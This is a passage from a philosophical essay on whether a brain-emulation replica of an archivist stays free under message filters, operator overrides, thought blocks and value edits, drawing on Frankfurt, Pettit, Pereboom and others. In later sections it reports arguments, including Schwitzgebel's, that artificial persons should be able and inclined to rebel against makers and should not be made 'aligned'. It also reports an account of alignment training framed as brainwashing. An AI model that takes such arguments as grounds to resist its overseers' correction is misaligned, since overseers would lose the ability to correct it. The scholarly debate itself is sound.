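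Limits on action can still threaten autonomy, because autonomy means governing one's conduct, and the replica needs some conduct to govern. If the filter deleted everything the replica wrote, so that none of its decisions affected anyone, the replica would have free will but no life of its own to direct. Blocking one kind of letter is much less serious, because the replica can still make friends, do its work well or badly, and argue with its manager.

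The number of blocked options is a poor measure of lost autonomy. If the replica makes 2,000 decisions, a limit on twenty of them affects 1%. An edit that stopped it from ever considering a certain brand of filing software might affect more decisions but matter less. Philip Pettit, who defends the republican theory of freedom, gives special weight to what he calls basic liberties. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) describes these as the choices people need in order to flourish in their society, including communicating with others. He also explains that closing one route need not remove an option, since someone who wants to write to a newspaper usually doesn't care whether she sends a letter or an email. So if the employer blocked the replica's email but still let it send letters, the replica would lose very little.

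An option also matters more for autonomy if it is the only way to act on something the agent cares about deeply. Not hiding a danger is one of the things the replica cares about most. A limit that stops it from acting on this concern after the company has ignored its warning therefore reduces its autonomy more than confinement to a server does, even though confinement removes far more options.

The replica can't recover its freedom of action by giving up. After fifteen vanished letters, it might persuade itself that regulators are useless and stop writing, and it would no longer feel frustrated. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit discusses Isaiah Berlin's objection to theories that would count this as a gain in freedom. Under such theories, a prisoner who longs to leave would become free merely by learning to like prison. Berlin concluded that a person is free only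 if every door is open, including those the person doesn't want to go through.

### An override that nobody uses

In the five situations where the overridden replica keeps quiet out of loyalty, the operator does nothing. But suppose she would have reversed a decision to speak in those cases too. The replica then could not have broken its silence, even though nobody interfered with it. Is the silence any less the replica's own because the operator was ready to step in?

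*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) helps to answer this with an example of an intervener who never needs to step in. The intervener, Black, wants Jones to make a particular decision but prefers not to interfere unnecessarily, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. Black can tell what Jones will decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before one kind of decision and never before the other. If Jones were about to decide differently, Black would make him decide as Black wants by a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain. Since Jones makes the desired decision unaided, Frankfurt concludes that he is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black there. Frankfurt adds that a programmed machine could take Black's place, so code could do the operator's job.

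Frankfurt led up to this example with cases of people who decide to do something and are then threatened with something terrible unless they do it. A replica might similarly decide to keep quiet out of loyalty before its employer threatens to delete any replica that talks. It might panic, forget its decision and keep quiet out of terror, or it might take the threat seriously but still keep quiet out of loyalty. Frankfurt would hold it responsible for its silence only in the second case. He proposes that people are excused when they acted *only* because they could not have done otherwise.

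The philosopher Greenspan recounts a case from one of Frankfurt's later essays that involves no manipulator. A man takes a drug simply because he likes its effects. He doesn't know that he is addicted and that the addiction would have made him take it anyway. His "dormant addiction" plays no part in what he does.

Fischer distinguishes guidance control from regulative control. Suppose a driver turns right in a car with a hidden steering fault that would have sent it right even if she had tried to turn left. She has guidance control, because she steers the car to the right in the normal way. She lacks regulative control, the power to make it go somewhere else. Fischer thinks responsibility requires only guidance control. On this view, the message-blocked replica guides its own silence in the five loyal cases, when the filter has nothing to delete. In the other fifteen, the filter deletes its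 message, so the replica does not guide its silence, just as a driver who steers left in the faulty car does not guide it to the right.

*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out a common objection that Frankfurt's example doesn't remove every alternative, since Jones could still have given the sign that would have prompted Black to intervene. The paper also gives Frankfurt's answer, that such a sign comes before any decision and has no moral significance of its own. Fischer similarly asks how such a "flicker" of freedom could make someone responsible. The answer is convincing for the replica. Even if a brief pattern in its state might have alerted the operator, that possibility doesn't explain why the replica was loyal.

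Alvarez raises a deeper objection in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*. She argues that these examples require a mechanism that could cause a person to perform an action he can't avoid performing, and that the nature of action makes this impossible. If she is right, the operator can't make the replica decide to keep quiet, and what happens in a reversal isn't the replica's decision at all. But the employer only needs to stop the letter from arriving, which doesn't require making the replica do anything. Fischer borrows an example from John Locke in which a man stays in a room because he wants to, not knowing that someone has locked the door. He stays voluntarily, even though he could not have left. The man could still have tried the door, which is why Frankfurt imagined an intervener, Black, who could control the decision itself. The message block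 is like Locke's door, and the unused override is like Black.

Either way, the replica's five silences out of loyalty are as fully its own as Ines's are hers, because an override that never operates does not explain anything the replica did.

### Living under someone else's power

Republicans (in Pettit's sense, unrelated to any party) would still say that the replica is unfree, whether or not anyone uses the override. They start from the Roman idea that a slave with a kind master is still a slave, because even if the master lets him do whatever he likes for years, he acts by permission. Pettit compares the master to a doorkeeper who could shut an open door whenever he chose. Even if the doorkeeper never shuts it, anyone who walks through depends on his goodwill. Pettit calls this dependence domination and defines freedom as its absence.

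His understanding of interference is broad enough to cover most programmed limits. Someone interferes with a choice by removing, replacing or misrepresenting an option. The message block removes the option of reaching the regulator. A threat to delete the replica replaces the option "reveal" with "reveal and cease to exist". The thought block could count as an extreme case of misrepresentation, since it hides that the option exists.

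On this theory, however, even the faithful replica is dominated. The employer hasn't changed anything in it, but could edit, pause or delete it at any time. A republican would reach the same verdict on every row of the table except Ines's, and even she isn't entirely safe from domination. Pettit's own example is an employee whose boss could fire her for speaking out but happens not to. But Ines can resign, sue or find another job, and her boss can't edit her intentions. Pettit allows for such differences of degree. Power dominates more when it is lasting rather than a chance opportunity, and when its holder can use it with little difficulty or risk. An employer that owns the server and answers to nobody has about as much power of this kind as anyone could have.

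The theory also distinguishes between replicas that the table treats as the same. If a programming error deletes the letters, the replica reveals nothing, as with the filter, but nobody dominates it through the error. Pettit adds that the dominating party must know about its power. If a former engineer left an override in the code and everyone has forgotten it, then strictly speaking nobody has the power to use it. The override would start to matter once someone learned about it from the documentation.

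Frankfurt and Pettit can both be right because they address different questions. Pettit says he is writing about social freedom, not free will, and Frankfurt was asking who is responsible for an action, not whether anyone should have Black's power. The unused override leaves the replica's decision its own, but whether the replica can keep making its own decisions depends on someone else. Similarly, a person can govern herself while living under a ruler who could stop her at any moment. She still has good reason to want him gone, partly because she governs herself now and could lose that ability.

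That dependence may also affect what the replica decides. If it knows about the operator, it may begin to avoid subjects that attract her attention. It might soften its letters, then write fewer of them, and come to believe that it has changed because it has matured. The override has then influenced its conduct without anyone using it, and Frankfurt's defence no longer applies, because the replica is not acting as it would have without the operator.

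### Phobias, cravings and the mast

People also have limits they didn't choose, and nobody concludes that human beings in general are automata. The comparison helps only if the human limit is relevantly similar to the programmed one.

A woman with severe agoraphobia might miss her sister's funeral but run into the street if her kitchen caught fire. Like the overridden replica, she understands why she ought to go but is stopped before she can act, though by fear rather than an operator. Fischer and Ravizza's theory requires only that *some* sufficient reason would lead a person to act otherwise, and the fire would, so critics have used cases like hers against it. It seems too generous to conclude that she has the control she needs over missing the funeral. Burdman's account, on which control comes in degrees, fits her better, since she has a little control but not enough.

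Her limit can also shrink with treatment. *Taking Control with Mechanisms of Psychotherapy* (2022) argues that successful exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear in gradual steps, makes them more responsive to reasons. The overridden replica can't reduce its limit through practice, because the operator corrects it every time.

Addiction is more complicated than philosophers' examples suggest. Burdman argues that addicts have some control over their drug use, but not full control. Heavy smokers get through long flights without a cigarette. In experiments, some drug users chose money over a drug, and some treatment programmes work by rewarding patients for staying off drugs. Some users deliberately go through withdrawal so that the drug will have a stronger effect afterwards and cost them less. Yet many people who are painfully aware of the harm they are doing try hard to stop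 and fail.

Like the overridden replica, such a person has some of her decisions defeated. The two theories disagree about her too, but in the opposite direction from their disagreement about the thought block. On the reasons-responsiveness theory, she has partial control, since she would put off the next dose for a good enough reason. On the higher-order account, her will isn't free when she takes the drug against the will she wants to have, however flexibly she goes about it.

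Indoctrination comes closest to the thought block. A boy raised in a closed sect may reach adulthood without ever considering that he could leave. But if he meets someone who left, or finds a book about leaving, he may start to consider it. The thought block has to prevent that too, which makes it more thorough than most indoctrination.

Never considering an option isn't in itself a loss of autonomy. Because of her values, Ines has never thought of using the papers to blackmail the company. If someone proposed it, she would understand the proposal, see how she could gain from it and refuse in disgust. The thought-blocked replica can't consider disclosure even when a visitor spells it out. A useful test of whether a gap in someone's thinking is a limit on her or part of her character is whether she can consider the missing option once another person mentions it.

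The same test helps with people who say they cannot do otherwise because of what they care about. Martin Luther is supposed to have refused to recant with the words "Here I stand; I can do no other." If Ines read about the poisoned town and said she couldn't keep quiet, we wouldn't think she had a disorder. She has considered silence, knows how speaking may harm her, and still can't bring herself to keep quiet. Under Frankfurt's 1969 principle she can still get credit for speaking, because she speaks not *only* because she can't do otherwise but because she really wants to. The thought-blocked replica can't do otherwise either, but its inability gets in the way of what it cares about instead of coming from it.

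Ulysses is the hardest case to match. In the *Odyssey*, he wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. When the song begins he begs, and they tie him tighter. Judged only by that moment, he is as badly off as the message-blocked replica, because he has decided to go to the Sirens and others stop him.

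Ulysses differs in that he asked for the ropes. Pettit holds that a hindrance doesn't reduce a person's freedom if it is subject to that person's own will. That fits Ulysses only if we count the will he had in the morning, since nobody obeys him in the afternoon. But he had good reasons for the arrangement, chose people he trusted, and knew they would untie him once the ship had passed the Sirens. Burdman mentions a modern equivalent, in which people with an addiction take medication that will make them sick if they use the drug.

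A replica could do the same thing. Suppose it notices that it writes cruel letters when it is angry, and asks the engineers to hold its outgoing messages overnight so that it can withdraw them in the morning. This filter could share most of its code with the one that deletes letters to the regulator, yet it helps the replica govern itself rather than restraining it. That difference can't be determined from the code alone, because it depends on who asked for the filter, what it is for and who can switch it off.

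### Knowing about the limit

A message-blocked replica that doesn't know about the filter believes it has reported fifteen wrongs. It waits for the inspectors, wonders why they don't come, and perhaps concludes that the regulator is corrupt. If it learns about the filter, it loses nothing and can start to plan. It could ask a visitor to carry a message, refuse to work on the archive, or tell its manager what it thinks of him.

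The replica's score in the table might get worse once it knows that no letter will get out, because people can't sincerely decide to do what they know to be impossible. It may stop deciding to write to the regulator and only wish that it could. The fifteen decisions would then fall to zero, even though its character and judgment hadn't changed. Counting decisions therefore works best when the replica doesn't know about the limit or still hopes to get around it.

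Knowing about the operator would change how the overridden replica sees itself. People who can't explain something they did tend to look for a motive, so the replica might decide that it filed the papers because it is a coward. If it knew about the operator, it could keep a diary of what it had decided just before each lapse and disown the five reversals. It still couldn't control them, but it wouldn't gradually come to judge its own character by the operator's choices.

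The thought block is harder for the replica to learn about, because to know exactly what the block hides, it would have to think the blocked thought. But an engineer could still tell it, "There is a kind of response to wrongdoing that you can't think of." It might then cope as people cope with the blind spot in each eye, which they can't see but can allow for. It could say to a visitor, "Show these papers to Ines and ask her what she would do." The engineers would have to block that too, and each added block would slightly reduce the replica's ability to think about wrongdoing.

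Not everyone agrees that ignorance is the worse condition. Pettit's 2026 paper responds to Niko Kolodny, who thinks the deeper wrong is subordination, or standing beneath another person as an inferior. On Pettit's account of this view, greater power subordinates someone only if it registers with the people involved, for instance when the stronger party uses it openly or the weaker one feels fear or gratitude. A replica that has never heard of the operator may therefore not be subordinate to her, but could become so on learning that she exists. Pettit holds that the replica was dominated all along, and that people who learn they were in another's power learn that they were never fully free. Hearing about the override may humiliate the replica, but Pettit seems right that it was already dominated, since the operator had the same power over it before.

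Whether the replica can challenge a limit matters more than whether it knows about it. Pettit calls power "arbitrary" when nothing checks it, whether it is used well or badly. If the replica could take any limit to an independent reviewer who would hear both sides and could order the employer to remove it, the employer could no longer impose limits at will. Pettit's test of a free person is whether she can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. A replica might pass this test if the reviewer were willing to rule against the employer, but it would fail if it could only complain to the employer.

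Sometimes the replica might lose its challenge and agree with the result. For example, the reviewer might explain that the filter also prevents the release of former employees' medical records held in the archive. After thinking about this, the replica could decide that it would want such a filter even if it were free to refuse one, as long as letters about health dangers could still get through. Its position would then be much like that of a doctor bound by confidentiality rules she would choose herself.

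## Is a replica free if it was made to want what its makers want?

An employer could avoid arguing with its replica about filters by making the replica agree. Suppose engineers weaken the replica's hatred of cover-ups, strengthen its loyalty to the company, and make it glad to be this way. When it reads about the poisoned water, it understands what the company did. If a visitor suggests going to the regulator, it considers the suggestion and declines. It doesn't want to tell anyone, and it doesn't wish that it wanted to.

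No filter deletes this converted replica's letters, and no operator reverses its choices. It can consider disclosure when someone raises the idea, as Ines can consider blackmail, so it isn't thought-blocked either. It passes Frankfurt's test because it wants to be moved by the desire that moves it. If the engineers were careful, it also responds to reasons, and might speak up to save a colleague from a gas leak. Fischer and Ravizza could object to its history, but not to how it now decides.

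Frankfurt would say that the replica's will is its own, whatever its history. But the engineers installed the replica's approval of its loyalty along with the loyalty itself, so the approval is weak evidence that the loyalty belongs to the replica. Still, Ines didn't choose the causes of her own approval either. Her parents may have given her both a conscience and the habit of being proud of it. Anyone who thinks the replica is less free than Ines has to explain how the engineers' influence differs from her parents' influence.

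### Professor Plum and Ernie

Some philosophers argue that there is no difference that matters, and that neither kind of agent is free. Derk Pereboom gave the best-known argument of this type in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) and revised it in later work. He tells four stories about Professor Plum, who decides to kill a woman called White because he will gain from her death:

1. Just before Plum deliberates, a neuroscientist presses a button that makes his thinking more selfish, and he decides to kill White.
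2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time. Years later, this leads him to the same decision.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum grew up in the ordinary way in a deterministic world. The past and the laws of nature made him selfish and led to his decision.

According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the process behind Plum's decision meets the conditions compatibilists have proposed in all four stories. Plum doesn't act on an irresistible urge, he approves of the desire he acts on, and he would have decided differently if his reasons had been different enough. Pereboom claims that Plum isn't responsible in the first story, and that no difference between one story and the next could make him responsible. It follows that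 Plum isn't responsible in the fourth story either, even though there he is like anyone else in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that causes beyond his control determine his decision in every story.

Alfred Mele's zygote argument needs only one story. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe, so she works out which fertilised egg would grow into a man who brings the event about. She assembles that egg, atom by atom, in a woman called Mary. Nobody interferes afterwards. The man, Ernie, grows up healthy and self-controlled, thinks the matter through, and does what Diana planned. Mele adds that if Ernie has any values he couldn't get rid of, they play no part in motivating him. The argument then runs:

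1. Ernie does not act freely, because of how Diana produced him.
2. In a deterministic universe, no difference between the way Diana produced Ernie and the way ordinary people come into existence affects whether they act freely.
3. Therefore nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely.

According to Kearns, this argument keeps Mele from endorsing compatibilism.

If Pereboom or the zygote argument is right, the converted replica isn't free, but neither is the faithful one if its program is deterministic, or Ines if her world is. In that case, the edit took no freedom from the replica, because it had none before. These arguments therefore give little support to someone who thinks the employer has taken something important from it.

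### Hard-line and soft-line replies

Compatibilists have two main ways to reply. The hard-line reply accepts that engineered and ordinary agents are alike, and says that the engineered ones can be free. Michael McKenna goes through Pereboom's stories in reverse, starting with the ordinary Plum, who at least might be responsible even if determinism is true. If nothing important changes from one story to the next, then the Plum of the first story might be responsible too. McKenna claims only that Pereboom hasn't shown the opposite. Pereboom answers that we usually overlook the causes of people's decisions, and that the stories about neuroscientists make those causes visible. He argues that someone with an open mind should therefore let these stories change her view of the ordinary Plum.

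In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer treats Ernie the same way. He imagines an ordinary couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie in a deterministic world. If Ernie meets the compatibilist's conditions when he acts thirty years later, a compatibilist will hold him responsible. Fischer then supposes that John and Mary conceived him because they hoped he would do exactly that. He thinks their hopes are irrelevant to Ernie's responsibility, and replacing the couple with a goddess who has similar plans changes nothing. *Aborting the zygote argument* (2012) also defends compatibilism. It rejects four ways of understanding Mele's argument and extends the criticism to manipulation arguments in general.

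Both sides can accept that the cases are alike, but this doesn't settle whether to give up the belief that the ordinary person is responsible or the belief that the manipulated one isn't. Fischer's version is persuasive because the planning ends before Ernie exists, and nobody alters his mind afterwards. It is much harder to believe that Plum is responsible in the first story, since the neuroscientist changes how he thinks moments before he decides.

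Defenders of the soft-line reply look for a difference between manipulation and ordinary causes. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that a manipulator who acts directly on someone's decision becomes part of the process that produces it. The process is then no longer an exercise of that person's agency, so he hasn't acted intentionally and therefore hasn't acted freely. Ordinary deterministic causes don't have this effect. Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, also defends a soft-line reply of this type.

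This fits the operator who reversed the overridden replica's decisions, but it doesn't obviously fit the converted replica. If the engineers finish on Tuesday and the replica reads the papers on Wednesday, it reaches its decision without any help. A soft-line compatibilist who thinks the replica isn't free needs to identify a difference that lasts after the engineers have left.

### Values replaced overnight

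Mele describes people who wake up with new values. In one case, a kind woman becomes a killer overnight, losing values she had held for years. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2024) retells a less violent case about two graduate students. Ann is industrious, while Beth works less but is thriving in her own way. The dean can't stand this, so he hypnotises Beth to make her psychologically identical to Ann in every relevant respect. The two now work equally hard and approve of it equally, yet it is natural to think that only Ann governs herself.

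A compatibilist can say that Ernie is free and Beth isn't, because the dean took away the character Beth already had, while Diana only gave Ernie his. *Manipulation, Moral Responsibility, and Bullet Biting* (2013), also by Mele, discusses both kinds of story and which unwelcome verdicts compatibilists should accept. If they accept that Ernie is free, they need only grant that someone can plan a free person's life. To accept that Beth is free, they would have to say that a dean can turn anyone into anyone else and leave her as much in charge of herself as before.

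The difference doesn't depend on determinism. Hypnosis with only a 90% chance of working would still have pushed aside what Beth cared about if it succeeded. Nor does the difference depend on whether the new values are worse. Even if Beth gets a better degree, the dean has still decided what she should want.

### Beings made to serve

If a being planned from the beginning can be free, makers might avoid Beth's problem by creating servants who want to serve from their first moment. Petersen (2007) defends this in *The ethics of robot servitude*. He assumes that such robots would be people in the moral sense and that enslaving them would be wrong. But he argues that slavery means forcing someone to work against her will, and that a robot that loves doing laundry isn't working against its will.

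Petersen compares designing a being to love clean laundry to breeding retrievers to love fetching. Nobody wrongs a retriever by letting it fetch, and if it became as intelligent as a person and still loved fetching, it isn't obvious that letting it fetch would become wrong. We would find the task dull, but only because nobody bred us to enjoy it. Human desires also come from our design. Evolution made us want food and sex without our approval, and Petersen thinks a love of clean laundry is no more arbitrary than those desires or our taste for tea.

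People can argue themselves out of even their strongest built-in desires, as Gandhi did when he fasted and as celibate priests do. Petersen allows that a laundry robot might likewise decide to give up laundry, though its makers would have made this difficult, and that forcing it to continue would then be slavery.

Critics often reply that if making such robots is permissible, so is engineering human beings who love drudgery, like the lower castes in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Petersen shares the feeling that this would be wrong but finds it surprisingly hard to say why. Replacing a philosopher with a contented launderer might be a loss, but a robot servant needn't replace anyone, and adding a happy life to the world doesn't seem to make it worse. He also warns that people who would profit from robot servants have a strong motive to believe arguments like his.

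Bartek Chomanski concedes more than most critics do. In 2019 he granted that willing servants might benefit everyone on balance, and that by some accounts of autonomy they would be fully autonomous. But he argued that their makers show something like the vice of manipulativeness by designing people to want what suits the makers. He thought this would be true even if each servant had only an 80% chance of choosing to serve, though he admitted that any threshold might be arbitrary. In *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, he denies that this wrong is enough to justify criminalizing the practice. Maciej Musiał, in *Can we design artificial persons without being manipulative?*, argues that the charge applies to many kinds of designed people besides servants, and looks for cases where it does not apply.

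Chomanski's objection applies well to Ines's employer, but it doesn't show that the converted replica isn't free. An aunt might manipulate two people into meeting, and they might still love each other freely. To show that the replica has lost some of its autonomy, a critic has to identify damage in the replica itself or in its relation to its makers.

Bales tries to find it in both. The servants he considers are as intelligent as people and enjoy their work. They could leave at any time, and nobody overwrote any earlier desires to produce them. However, they want nothing except to serve. He assumes that a person's autonomy depends partly on her relations with other people and partly on how she came to have her desires. His argument can be put like this:

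1. Autonomy requires self-respect, which includes treating one's own agency as valuable apart from what anyone else wants.
2. Autonomy also requires that one's desires not result from influences that disrespect one's agency.
3. A willing servant wants things only because its masters want them, so it lacks this self-respect.
4. Makers who design someone to be like this treat her as a tool, which disrespects her agency.
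5. Therefore both the content and the origin of the servant's desires impair its autonomy.

Bales supports the third premise with Thomas Hill's example of a wife who wears, cooks and does whatever her husband prefers. Even she has some wishes of her own, while the servant has none. Bales replies to Petersen's retriever example that dogs have plenty of desires that don't depend on ours, and often want to fetch long after their owners want to stop.

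The first premise will meet the most resistance. Frankfurt's theory doesn't restrict what a person can want, so a follower of Frankfurt could call the servant undignified but still free. The second and fourth premises are more useful in the replica's case. Bales cares whether the makers gave someone her desires for her own good, with room to reflect on them, or because those desires suited the makers. He doesn't think design itself is the problem, and doubts that he would be less autonomous if a god had designed him.

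Bales argues that designing a servant could be wrong even if the servant wouldn't otherwise exist, because an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. For example, a husband shouldn't secretly change his wife's restaurant order to something healthier, even if she ends up no worse off. A couple shouldn't have a child in order to sell it into slavery, even if the child's life would be better than no life. Bales admits that he may be applying human standards to beings with different needs, but this is less of a worry with a replica, because its needs are copied from a human.

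### Room to change one's mind

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) propose two rules for makers of beings that deserve the same moral consideration as humans. The first is that such a being should appreciate its own worth. Their example of how makers could break this rule is a talking cow in a Douglas Adams novel that longs to become a diner's steak. The second is that the being should have enough time and experience to explore its values and perhaps change them.

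Schwitzgebel and Garza support the second rule by comparing two space probes. Sun Probe is conscious, and its makers have given it a passion for diving into the Sun to collect data. It starts its dive as soon as it wakes and believes it chose freely. Second Probe grows up among robot parents and teachers, encounters other ways of living, and gradually decides to become a solar scientist. It ends up with the same values as Sun Probe and makes the same dive for the same reasons, so only their memories differ. They think Second Probe chooses more autonomously because it had the chance to choose something else.

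Schwitzgebel (2025) has since pressed the point about self-respect in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, arguing that a happy servant is defective whatever its past. If it is good to recognise the worth of every other person, it would be strange to make an exception of oneself. If you saw a train full of passengers in a mirror and respected them all, he says, it would be odd to stop respecting one of them when you noticed it was you. A person with self-respect won't always put other people's goals first, so he concludes that makers shouldn't try to guarantee that an artificial person will. In *Humanlike*, a summary of his book manuscript, Schwitzgebel (2026) adds that artificial beings with humanlike moral standing should be both able and inclined to rebel if people mistreat them.

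The converted replica shows a limit of the argument from self-respect. The engineers removed its concern for the town but not for itself, so it might still refuse unpaid overtime, insist on politeness and object to deletion. It isn't a mere servant in Bales's sense either, because it still loves music and dislikes its manager. Its makers could fully obey the rule about self-respect and still take away its conscience. The rule about exploring values does apply to it, since the employer wants its loyalty to last.

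### When the wants already existed

Petersen defends making servants only when their makers start from scratch. He calls it "uncontroversially wrong" to give an existing person servile desires against her will. In Ines's case, the employer first ran a faithful replica, learned that it would go to the regulator, and then changed it. That replica had a will of its own, and the change went against it. So what the employer did was wrong even by the standard of the best-known defence of designed servants.

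Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, reach a similar conclusion about an imaginary brain emulation called Emma, who is based on scans of thousands of people rather than one. The company that owns her repeatedly tests her, erases thoughts it considers dangerous and adjusts her, until she holds the values it wants and feels that they are her own. Bradley and Saad call this brainwashing. They add that Petersen's argument doesn't justify this treatment, because the company can't create Emma with the right values from the start and has to train them into her.

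Mele's conditions don't quite cover the converted replica. They require that the person held her old values for years and was responsible for having them. A replica that has run for a week meets neither requirement unless it is a continuation of Ines. But Mele presents these conditions as sufficient to rule out responsibility, not necessary. The replica had convictions it would have defended if asked, which makes its case much more like Beth's than Ernie's.

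The employer could try to avoid this by editing the stored scan before running it. Then the engineers would not be overruling the will of an existing replica. This is closer to what Diana did, but she started with atoms, whereas the engineers start with a file that already contains a hatred of cover-ups and the reasons for it. When the replica wakes, it still remembers the faulty boiler, the guest in hospital and the years of shame, but it finds that it doesn't mind hiding a poisoned water supply, and it will probably wonder why.

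If the engineers leave the replica to wonder, it may reason its way back to Ines's view. They can instead protect their work by dulling the shame, blurring the memory, or making the replica lose interest whenever it approaches the subject. Each of these changes stops something the replica knows from affecting what it wants. A robot that loves laundry needs no such protection, because nothing else in its mind conflicts with that love.

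This gives compatibilists a difference that remains after the engineers have finished their work. If the replica's loyalty survives only because the engineers have shielded it from the replica's memories and reasoning, then the replica isn't governing itself when it acts on that loyalty, however much it approves. Its approval would count for more if it could withdraw it. If the engineers instead left its memories alone and told it what they had done, it might still believe, after a year of thinking about the hostel and arguing with visitors, that employees should keep their employers' secrets. The belief could then fairly be called its own, although the engineers had no right to bias it toward that belief at the start.

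The same standard explains how engineers differ from most parents. Parents also give children values and teach them to be proud of those values, but children can usually use some of what they learned to criticise the rest. When parents make that impossible, as in a closed sect, people doubt the children's autonomy too. A sceptic such as Pereboom won't be satisfied, because the replica's year of reflection may be just as determined as its original loyalty, but he would say the same of Ines.

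### Could Ines agree to it in advance?

The employer might ask Ines to sign a form before the scan, agreeing that the engineers may make the replica loyal. If the replica will be a continuation of Ines, she is binding her own future self, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. But he did it for his own good and for one afternoon, whereas the edit is for the employer's good and has no end date. Ulysses could also still regret the arrangement, while the edit removes the wish that might make the replica regret it.

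If the replica will be someone new, Ines is agreeing on another person's behalf, as parents do when they consent to a child's operation. We accept their consent because the child can't yet decide and the operation is supposed to help the child. Parents don't have the authority to let a company weaken their child's conscience to make the child a more convenient employee.

Bradley and Saad raise several problems with getting consent from Emma herself. Her consent can't authorise the process that produces it. It should be informed, but the company has to deceive her to test her. If the treatment mainly benefits others, the evidence of consent should be especially strong, as it is when someone offers a kidney to a stranger. Because her mind keeps changing, agreement at one stage doesn't show that she still agrees at the next.

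Asking Ines beforehand avoids the first problem, since nobody has edited her. The second problem remains, but now because she may sign with padded expenses in mind, without knowing that the archive contains evidence of a poisoned town. The last problem gets worse, because only the replica could withdraw the consent later, and the engineers will have removed its reason to do so.

If Ines signs before the engineers scan her, a faithful replica will remember signing and why. The engineers could run it and ask whether it still agrees. If it does, they don't need her signature, and if it refuses, it is hard to see why her signature should count for more than its refusal. It might well refuse, because Ines signed knowing that she would keep her conscience, and the replica knows that it won't keep its own. The employer could avoid hearing a refusal by never running the faithful version, but that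 wouldn't mean the replica had agreed.

The replica's own consent could make a similar edit acceptable. Suppose its shame about the hostel is so strong that it can't sleep or work. It asks the engineers to reduce the shame, and they warn that the edit may also make it less sensitive to danger. It agrees, provided they ask it again in a month and restore the old settings if it wants them back. Like the overnight hold on its angry letters, this edit would help the replica govern itself.

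### Choosing someone who is already willing

An employer may be able to get willing workers by choosing whom to copy, without editing anyone. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy in which brain emulations do most of the work. Employers can copy minds long before anyone understands them well enough to redesign them, so they look for people who work hard and accept the strange conditions of an emulation's life, including having many copies. They then run huge numbers of copies of those few people.

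Suppose Ines's employer tests replicas of a thousand archivists and finds Morag. She came to believe, after an anonymous leak ruined an innocent colleague, that employees should take their worries to the board and never to outsiders. The employer runs ten thousand faithful replicas of her. Each one that reads about the poisoned water is horrified, writes to the board, and does nothing more.

The employer gets the same silence from Morag's replicas as from the converted one, but it didn't give them the belief that keeps them silent. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the difference with a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but not how any particular child learned to. Likewise, the employer's choice explains why its server is full of Morags, but they think as they do because of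 Morag's life. They are as autonomous in their silence as she would be, although the employer has power over all of them and the town's water is still poisoned.

This case also supports the hard-line reply about Ernie. Diana could have searched through millions of naturally formed eggs for one that would grow into the man she needed. If choosing Morag leaves her replicas free, choosing that egg should leave the man free too. Suppose instead that Diana can't find a natural egg, so she assembles an exact duplicate of it. The man who grows from it has the same character, childhood and reasons. He hardly seems less free because Diana built the egg instead of finding it. The comparison doesn't support the employer that edited Ines's replica, because Diana didn't remove anyone's convictions in either version.

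Selection can also turn into editing. The engineers might make a thousand copies of Ines's file, change each one slightly at random, show them all the papers, and keep the one most inclined to stay silent. After a few hundred rounds they would have a loyal replica, though nobody would have written the loyalty. That loyalty would come from a search the employer ran for its own benefit, not from anything that had happened to Ines, whereas Morag's belief comes from what happened to her colleague. The replica's loyalty would therefore be no more its own than if the engineers had deliberately edited it in.

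An employer could get loyalty from a replica of Ines even without changing what she wants, by choosing when to scan her. Emma's company finds that she does many bureaucratic tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday, and it keeps returning her to states like that. Ines's employer could scan her on a morning when she feels grateful for her job and trusts her manager, and reset the replica to that morning every night. Ines took years to turn her shame about the hostel into a conviction, but this replica would have at most a day to reconsider before each reset.

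## How could anyone tell an autonomous replica from an automaton?

A replica whose employer resets it every night would say each evening that it had kept the company's secrets by choice. The converted replica would say the same about its silence, and the faithful one about its letter to the regulator, so asking them is not enough to tell which of them governs itself.

### What the replica says about itself

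A faithful replica will say that it chooses freely because Ines would have said so. Copying her brain also copies whatever makes her talk about her choices, so the replica would say these words whether or not they were true. Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief, shows how little they prove. Let C be the claim that the replica really chooses, and R its report that it does. Then

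odds of C after hearing R = odds of C before × P(R if C) / P(R if not C)

where P(R if C) is the probability that the replica would give the report if it did choose. If it would give the report either way, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were. A language model that learned from human writing may also say that it chooses, because people say so. An employer could even add a line of code that made the replica deny it.

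Ines's own testimony is also limited evidence. List points out that someone could experience free will without having it, and Lloyd thought that deciders feel free because they can't foresee their own decisions. So even if Ines is sincere, her testimony mainly shows how deciding feels to her.

A replica's reports are more useful when different kinds of replica would report different things. The overridden replica would say that it meant to write to the regulator and then found itself filing the papers, which is a good reason to look for an operator. The message-blocked replica would say that it had sent fifteen letters, and someone could ask the regulator whether they arrived. But the thought-blocked and converted replicas would say that nothing was wrong, so a replica that doesn't complain may still have limits.

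### List's test

List suggests asking how we can best explain what a system does. He holds that a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

1. It is an intentional agent, which means that it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. It has more than one course of action open to it.
3. It controls what it does, because those beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to its actions.

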